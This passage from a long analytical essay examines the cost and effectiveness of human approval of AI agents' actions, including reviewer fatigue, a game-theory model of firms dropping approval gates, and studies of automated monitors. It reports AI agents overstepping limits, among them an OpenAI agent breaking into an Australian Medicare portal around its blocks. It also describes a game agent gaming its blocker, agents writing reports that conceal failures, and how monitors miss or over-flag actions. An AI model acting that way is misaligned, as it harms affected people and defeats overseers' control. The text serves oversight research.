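The case for sending fewer requests is thus weaker than its popularity suggests. It rests on a plausible mechanism and on the decline that Anthropic saw, which fatigue may not fully explain. Turan proposes measuring the fatigue curve on real reviewers. An experiment could give similar groups of users 10, 50 or 200 prompts a day, with the same dangerous requests among them. Half of each group would see only the command, and the other half would also see its effects and the user's original instruction. If people shown ten bare commands a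 day still approved most of the dangerous ones, developers would know that cutting prompts isn't enough.

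## What human pace costs, and whether competitors will pay it

The most informative approval prompt in the last experiment took people about 33 seconds to answer. That is a short time for one request, but a company with thousands of agents has to answer many thousands of requests an hour. Besides paying reviewers, it loses work time because agents stand idle while their requests wait and reviewers with other work lose their concentration. Some jobs never go to an agent because supervising it would take longer than doing the job.

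### Waiting, interruptions and abandoned jobs

An agent that needs approval waits until somebody notices its request, which can take far longer than answering it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests ready for him in the morning. If it had needed approval at 10:20 and he had gone to bed, it would have worked for twenty minutes instead of seven hours.

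Waiting matters less on short jobs, because the user is probably still at the keyboard. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code's median stretch of work lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025.

The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once. Suppose four agents each make 20 requests an hour. Answering them at 33 seconds each takes 44 minutes and leaves 16 minutes, in gaps that average 12 seconds. Nobody can write software in gaps that short, so the company loses the engineer's whole hour. A programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which cancelled the speed he wanted from the agent.

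Abandoned jobs are the hardest loss to measure, because a job that nobody starts leaves no record. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto has agents compile his daily notes unattended. If the notes save him ten minutes a day but he had to spend eleven minutes approving 20 requests, he would be better off writing them himself. Some jobs are worth losing, though, such as the bank transactions that OpenAI trained Operator to decline. Some users also still choose human pace where mistakes are serious. Another Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each call by hand.

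### How many reviewers 30,000 agents would need

A person who takes 33 seconds per decision can handle about 109 requests an hour without a break. Assuming each agent makes 20 requests an hour, that person can supervise about five agents.

At any one time in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At 20 requests each, they would need about 5,500 reviewers on duty at all times. Because agents also work nights and weekends, a company whose staff work 40 hours a week would have to employ about 23,000 people to keep that many on duty.

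Escalating only some requests to people greatly reduces the number of reviewers needed. Before auto mode, the Nuro engineer had built a prototype that approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic's agents would need about 550 reviewers at once if they escalated 10% of requests, and 55 if they escalated 1%.

The assumed 20 requests an hour may be low. Anthropic analysed over a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour, and more than 12,000 people would have to be reviewing at any given time to approve every decision.

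Anthropic doesn't try to have people approve every action. An automated monitor checks each action before it runs, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines records of finished work and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Spending half an hour on each of those 50 would take 25 hours, less than one person's working week. The number of staff required rules out human approval of everything, but it doesn't explain why a company would stop at 50 cases a week.

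Whether reviewers are worth their wages also depends on what they catch. Suppose again that five requests in a thousand are dangerous, and that reading the thousand takes about nine hours. Reviewers who caught 76% of the dangerous requests, as people did with the fuller prompt, would spend about two and a half hours for each one they stopped. If they caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would spend about thirteen and a half hours. Either would be worthwhile to save a live database, but not a scratch file.

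### What companies pay for oversight

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that, for a bank's customer-service AI agent, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the running costs that vary with use, and tokens 20 to 25%. McKinsey, a consultancy, doesn't say how many banks the estimate covers. If it is roughly right, halving the oversight would cut these costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by about a ninth. A manager who needs savings will look first at cutting oversight. McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need review.

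That large share covers reviewing only some of the work. When agents help open bank accounts, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If the same cost shares apply there and reviewers check 15%, checking every run would make the agent about five times as expensive to operate. With partial review, the full cost of opening an account still falls in McKinsey's illustration, from $50–150 per customer to $10–30, including several teams of human overseers.

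Oversight takes a large share of the time partly because agents have made the rest of the work faster. Suppose a change to a program takes 80 minutes to write and 20 to review. An agent that writes it in eight minutes cuts the total from 100 minutes to 28, and review goes from 20% of the time to 71%, although the reviewer works at the same speed as before. Even an agent that wrote instantly couldn't bring the total below 20 minutes. The reviewer therefore looks like a bigger obstacle each time the agent gets faster. Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

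Anthropic also gives a figure for how much approval prompts reduce output. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. But users chose the mode, and the busiest programmers may have switched first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one company's move to AI coding tools, found that early adopters produced far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used the tools. The 25% is therefore probably too high an estimate of the prompts' effect.

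He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked staff to double their merged pull requests within a year, and they did so in ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only by half.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
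|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers did more careful reviewing than before but still fell behind. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

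These reviews covered finished code, so the study can't show how well approving individual actions would work. It does show that when human review couldn't keep up, the company let more work through without it. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But he and his colleagues warn that reversals miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain.

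Other research on code review supports this, though less clearly. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but reviews of AI-written code took about 20% longer. Automated help may not solve the problem. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up.

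### Users remove the gate themselves

A company can lose its approval gates without anyone in charge deciding to drop them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission checks, and many users keep the checks but write exceptions so broad that little is still checked.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some typed commands run without an approval prompt. A rule that allows one test command does little harm. But 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything written in a programming language such as Python, which can delete files or send data too. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of users with rules. About 24% of users have made the gate nearly meaningless if the figures cover only users with rules, and 48% have if they cover everyone. Auto mode suspends these rules, but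 they take effect again when the user leaves it.

To learn why people approve agents' requests, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (people could choose more than one answer). A third had become less careful over time, and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring.

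Interviewees repeatedly mentioned deadlines. One, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another often approved requests without much thought because he was rushing to finish. Competitive pressure affects approvals through delivery dates that leave no time for reading, long before a board discusses it.

About 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56% would never give an agent full control of the machine. This selective attention is sensible if dangerous requests look dangerous, but it wouldn't help with a harmful request that looks routine, such as "make clean" or one involving a file called report.csv.

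The real figures are probably worse, because Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. In the same survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, many more than said they read the requests carefully.

### Two firms and the same gate

Suppose firms A and B sell the same service, and each makes $10 million a year in profit when humans approve its agents' consequential actions. A firm that drops this approval step saves $2 million a year on reviewers. Its agents are also faster and cheaper, so it takes $4 million of profit from a rival that still requires approval. But incidents that approval would have prevented cost it an extra $3 million a year on average. The table gives A's profit first, in millions of dollars.

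| | B keeps its gates | B drops its gates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its gates | 10 and 10 | 6 and 13 |
| A drops its gates | 13 and 6 | 9 and 9 |

If B keeps its gates, A earns 13 by dropping its own and 10 by keeping them. If B drops its gates, A earns 9 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping them. A therefore earns more without gates whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop their gates and earn 9 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them.

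Let s be the saving on reviewers, m the profit that moves from the slower firm to the faster one, and c the incident costs that the gates would have prevented. Dropping the gates pays for a single firm when s + m > c. When both do it, m cancels out and each changes its profit by s − c. The firms are therefore trapped when

s < c < s + m

With the numbers above, c is 3, which is between 2 and 6. If c were below 2, both firms would gain by dropping their gates, and only outsiders would have a reason to object. If c were above 6, each firm would keep its gates without being asked.

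Harm to outsiders isn't included in c, which covers only the firm's own losses. Suppose incidents also do $5 million of harm to other people. If the firm were liable for all of it, c would rise to 8, and keeping the gates would become the more profitable choice. But some victims never learn which agent harmed them, and others can't afford to sue. In this example, the firm would keep the gates only if it expected to pay for more than 60% of the harm to outsiders.

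Customers can influence m by refusing to buy from firms without gates. If enough of them do, the faster firm gains less than $1 million from its rival and its advantage disappears. Customers need some way to check, since any supplier can claim that a person approves everything. They may also accept a substitute for human approval. Nuro's engineers hated approval prompts, but the company considered skipping permission checks too dangerous for security and legal reasons. Auto mode satisfied both the engineers and the company.

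Insurance could make the trap worse. If a policy covers incidents at the same price for every firm, the cost c falls close to zero for a firm that drops its gates. An insurer that charges more for ungated agents restores that cost, and the firm pays for the risk of a rare disaster through a yearly premium. But there is little evidence of how much harm gates prevent, which the insurer needs to know to set the price.

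Common rules work by making the choice the same for both firms. The expected penalty has to exceed the $3 million gain, so if inspectors catch one offender in ten each year, the fine must be over $30 million. The rule also has to require more than a click of approval, or firms will hire clerks to approve actions without reviewing them. The EU's oversight duties for high-risk systems don't generally require approval of each action. In The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines urge financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to risk. The article, written by an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. Requiring this would let firms drop checkpoints that don't control any risk.

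### Incidents cost money too

Defenders of human approval reply that careless firms eventually suffer losses. Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, and OpenAI had to halt valuable training runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Spending $2 million on reviewers looks like a cheap way to guard against losses like those.

The reply is right about the size of the losses, but the saving from gates, c, includes only the losses that reviewers prevent. The $3 million in the example could be 15% of the $20 million a firm would lose to incidents each year without gates. If reviewers prevented 60% of that loss, c would be $12 million, well above the $6 million that a firm gains by dropping its gates, and the trap would disappear. The business case for human approval therefore depends heavily on the disputed catch rate. A firm that believes Anthropic's 13.6% has little financial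 reason to keep its reviewers, however much it fears an incident.

Rare losses are also easy to ignore. If the $20 million represents a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $200 million, a manager who stays for three years has a 73% chance of never seeing an incident, but will see the savings on reviewers in every budget.

A third choice is to replace the reviewers with software. An automated reviewer that prevented as much harm as the people did, at little cost, would give a firm the $2 million saving and the $4 million from its rival without the extra incidents, making it a better choice than either human gates or no gates. Competition may therefore push companies towards automated review even if they take incidents seriously. It won't make them wait for proof that the software is as good as a careful person, because they need only believe that it is as good as their current reviewers.

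### Pledges to pause

Companies that develop AI face a similar choice about pausing a whole model. Anthropic's safety policy had required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities outgrew its safety controls. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

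That is A's reasoning in the right-hand column of the table, and it comes from a company that had publicly promised to resist it. It is weaker evidence about approval gates, since pausing a frontier model for months costs far more than reviewing an agent's actions. A company may also blame its rivals for a decision it wanted to make anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safeguards when they are more effective and cost about the same. Promises to match can help firms avoid this outcome, because neither has to adopt a safeguard first and remain the only one with it, but each must be able to see what the other is doing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

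OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn show that a company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. They followed serious incidents and lasted days or weeks. A rival can't win many customers in eleven days, so m stays small, and a short pause is much easier for a company to bear than a permanently slower product.

By September, several company leaders wanted a slower pace but disagreed about who should enforce it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a wider slowdown, and President Trump rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves.

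On 29 September, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a firm that breaks it keeps the full $3 million in the example. The auditors could still make a difference if they published their findings, because customers and insurers would then know which firms still required a person's approval and how often that person refused it.

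## Does slowing help when the agent is more capable than its reviewer?

Slowing agents to human pace gives reviewers more time. That is enough when the agent is only faster than they are. But when the agent's work depends on knowledge a reviewer lacks, the reviewer could study it for a week and still miss an error.

A simple model separates the two problems. Let c(t) be the chance that a reviewer catches a dangerous action after studying it for t minutes:

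c(t) = k × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here k is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer would recognise with unlimited time, and τ reflects how long the material takes to read. Extra time brings the part in brackets closer to 1 but does not change k. A reviewer with a high k and too little time faces a speed gap, while one with a low k faces a capability gap.

The earlier example of deleting 214 old drafts involves a speed gap. At ten files a second, the agent finishes in about 21 seconds, while the user needs about seven minutes to read the names at two seconds each. If k is 95% and τ is three minutes, the user's chance of catching a mistake is 10% within 20 seconds and 86% within seven minutes.

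Suppose an agent rewrites the code that encrypts a company's backups. The 2,000-line change passes every test, and the backups decrypt correctly. But the program sometimes reuses a nonce, a number that must be different each time the program encrypts something with the same key. With some common encryption methods, an attacker who obtains two backups with the same nonce can compare them and work out parts of both. A programmer who has never studied encryption might have a k of 5%. If τ is an hour, that programmer's chance of catching the flaw is about 3% after an hour and 5% after a full working day.

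Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents sometimes assume that code is correct once it passes its tests. They also describe experts relying too heavily on AI just outside their own field, such as when writing in an unfamiliar programming language. The value of k can also fall over time. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice at the work they may have to take over as the system does more of it.

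### When a check is easier than the work

Reviewers can sometimes judge work they couldn't have done. An agent may search millions of combinations to build a timetable for a school with 80 teachers, but a clerk can check in an afternoon that no teacher is booked in two rooms at once. The clerk doesn't need to know how the agent found the timetable, so k is high and extra time helps.

The encryption code has no such obvious check, but a cryptographer can supply one by telling the team to record every nonce and run a short program that looks for repeats. A programmer who knows little about encryption can then run the check on every new version. The check finds only repeated nonces, so it would miss a change that saved the encryption key in a public file.

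Slowing therefore has some value even when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge the change, because a two-day hold gives the team time to find a cryptographer. But the reviewer has to realise that they need one, and in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed a defect usually felt confident in the result. A rule that sends every change in encryption code to a specialist doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing the need.

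### A person, a blocker and three Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured the limits of human oversight as they tried to train game-playing agents that never took a catastrophic action, even while learning. This is difficult because a reinforcement learning agent normally has to make a mistake before it learns to avoid it.

The researchers picked three games and defined a catastrophe in each. The catastrophes were moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker replaced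 the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one the researchers trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, deaths fell from about one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

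An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed badly. Dying at the right moment lets a player repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker did not intervene because the screen looked different from its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames. Retraining the Blocker on the corrected labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

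Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time a person spends watching, t the time per observation, ρ the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was a little over four hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that careful would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or more than a year of 40-hour weeks. A blocker takes longer to train on a safer agent because the person has to wait longer for each mistake. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated at least a year of watching.

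These estimates cover only the speed gap. The researchers chose catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. They contrast these with losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier and only someone who understands the game could prevent it. Overseeing harder games thus already required too much human labor, even when the overseer could evaluate everything the agent did.

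### What today's automated reviewers inherit

Auto mode and Auto-review use much the same arrangement, with a person on call for a few cases. Saunders and colleagues had suggested calling the person only when the agent approached unfamiliar situations, provided that the system either blocked every new kind of catastrophe or made sure a person saw it. No current product is known to meet that condition, and auto mode missed 17% of the real overreach in Anthropic's test.

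The Blocker learned what to block only from one person's decisions in one game. Today's language-model reviewers have general knowledge and can follow written rules, so nobody has to watch an agent attempt 120 disasters first. Their knowledge may also cover things the user doesn't know. A classifier that imitated our programmer would approve the reused nonce, while a language model might recognise the problem.

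The Road Runner agent found the top corner by random exploration over millions of frames. A coding agent may find a gap in the reviewer's rules much sooner, because it can use the reason for a refusal to plan its next attempt.

### Finding the choices that nobody mentioned

On a long job, an agent makes many choices that it never brings to the user. A monitor that picked out the important ones could direct a reviewer or a specialist to the few that are worth extra time. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (October 2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues tested how well eight language models could pick out these important choices in software projects. Their benchmark has three sets of 100 examples.

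- **Missing requirements:** The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the projects' written descriptions. The monitor had to find rules in the code that the description no longer mentioned.
- **Silent changes:** They changed five behaviours in each project so that the code contradicted its description but still passed the existing tests. The monitor had to find all five.
- **Real sessions:** They took records of people working with coding agents and cut each one off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the choice behind the objection.

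With the original record of the real sessions, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55% of cases. For the silent changes, two other models graded the monitors' explanations of what had changed, giving scores from 0.13 to 0.69 out of 1. These tests were easier than real oversight in one respect, because the monitors' instructions included the facts that every session contained an important choice and that every altered project contained exactly five changes.

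Longer records made the task harder. For three of the models, the average share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that grouped each user request with the actions and replies that followed it. This raised the range of scores across all eight models to 37–61%, and it helped those three models most on the longest sessions.

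In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a choice worth raising with 50 that didn't.

| Monitor | Caught, original record | False alarms, original record | Caught, grouped record | False alarms, grouped record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna's high catch rate means little because it flagged nearly every session. GLM-5.3 with the grouped record was best at distinguishing sessions that contained an important choice from those that didn't, but it would still interrupt people often. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained an important choice, it would flag 27 of them along with 152 others, so only about one alert in seven would involve an important choice.

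Sun and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or set low, so the same models might do better with more computing time. The real sessions also leave out the hardest cases, because a user had objected to something in every one and so had already recognised the problem without special help. A reused nonce that no user noticed couldn't appear in that set. The results are therefore better evidence of whether monitors can save a busy reviewer time than of whether they can find flaws the reviewer doesn't know enough to spot.

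### Eighty-three days before anyone told Australia

A reviewer's knowledge and reading speed make no difference if nobody checks what the agent is doing. In June 2026 an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

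- **19 June:** The agent made the portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read internal files and created a small test file.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after a review that covered billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an inbox where Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, receives security tips from the public.
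- **11 September:** Staff saw the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the review began partly because of the Hugging Face attack in July. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach even later. The Australian government's systems hadn't detected it either, and Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the official investigation will examine why.

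In the earlier harm bound, nearly all of T passed before anyone knew there was something to stop. If the break-in took an hour, slowing the agent tenfold would have stretched it to ten hours, and OpenAI would still have discovered it weeks later. People also couldn't have read all the records. At one minute per run, one person would need about 1,900 years to read the records of a billion runs.

The breach is poor evidence that the agent was more capable than a human reviewer, because a security engineer who saw its requests would probably have recognised an intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks. Software that paused an agent after several refusals from an outside website could have brought the case to a person in June, though it would also stop agents that had only mistyped a password.

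OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the portal held only aggregated statistics. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have responded better.

### What to do with work that reviewers can't judge

Before choosing a remedy, a company needs to know whether its reviewers lack time or expertise. It could plant known flaws in changes like the encryption one and give some reviewers five minutes per change, others two hours, and others two hours with a specialist on call. It could also include sound changes to check whether reviewers were simply rejecting more of everything. If reviewers do much better with two hours alone, slowing the agent is worth the delay. If only the specialist helps, the company has to pay for specialists or limit what the agent does.

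One such limit is a rule that reviewers refuse anything the agent can't explain to them. This is safer than letting reviewers approve changes they don't understand, but the company loses good work. If reviewers can't follow 30% of changes and 2% of those contain a serious flaw, they would refuse 49 sound changes for every flawed one. A fluent explanation may also leave out the flaw. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own reasoning and write reports that conceal failures. The company could test the rule by comparing how often reviewers accept flawed and sound changes with and without the agent's explanation. If explanations raise both rates equally, they are persuading reviewers without helping them spot flaws.

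Another approach is to split the work into parts a reviewer can check. The agent might deliver its 2,000 lines as 20 changes, each with a stated purpose and its own test. This suits work with clear boundaries, and a specialist can concentrate on the two or three parts that involve encryption. But someone has to decide where to divide the work, and a flaw can arise from how the parts interact. One part might count nonces up from zero whenever the program starts, while another restarts the program every night. A reviewer could reasonably approve both, and the nonces would repeat every night. As with the supplier invoices, steps that are acceptable separately cause harm together. Planting some flaws within single parts and others across several would show how much protection splitting gives.

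A company can also restrict the agent to reversible actions, so that reviewers don't have to understand everything in advance. It could let the agent write the new encryption code and test it on invented data, but not install it. This postpones the difficult decision until someone wants to use the code. The restriction protects the company only if people notice a problem while they can still undo it. Reinstalling the old code wouldn't protect backups that an attacker had already copied. The company needs evidence of how long similar flaws usually stay hidden. If such flaws take months to surface and an action can be undone for only 30 days, the company should treat the action as irreversible.

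The remaining option is not to use the agent for that work. This makes most sense when a mistake would seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as the customers whose data is in the backups. But it gives up the agent's good work, and the people who replace it also make mistakes. If specialists introduce a serious flaw in one change out of 100 and the agent in one out of 200, keeping the agent out doubles the number of serious flaws.

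Deciding whether to keep it out requires experts to audit both on the same kind of work. This takes a long time when flaws are rare. As in the staged rollout, being confident that the rate of serious flaws is below one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 changes without one. At two hours per change, one expert would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work.
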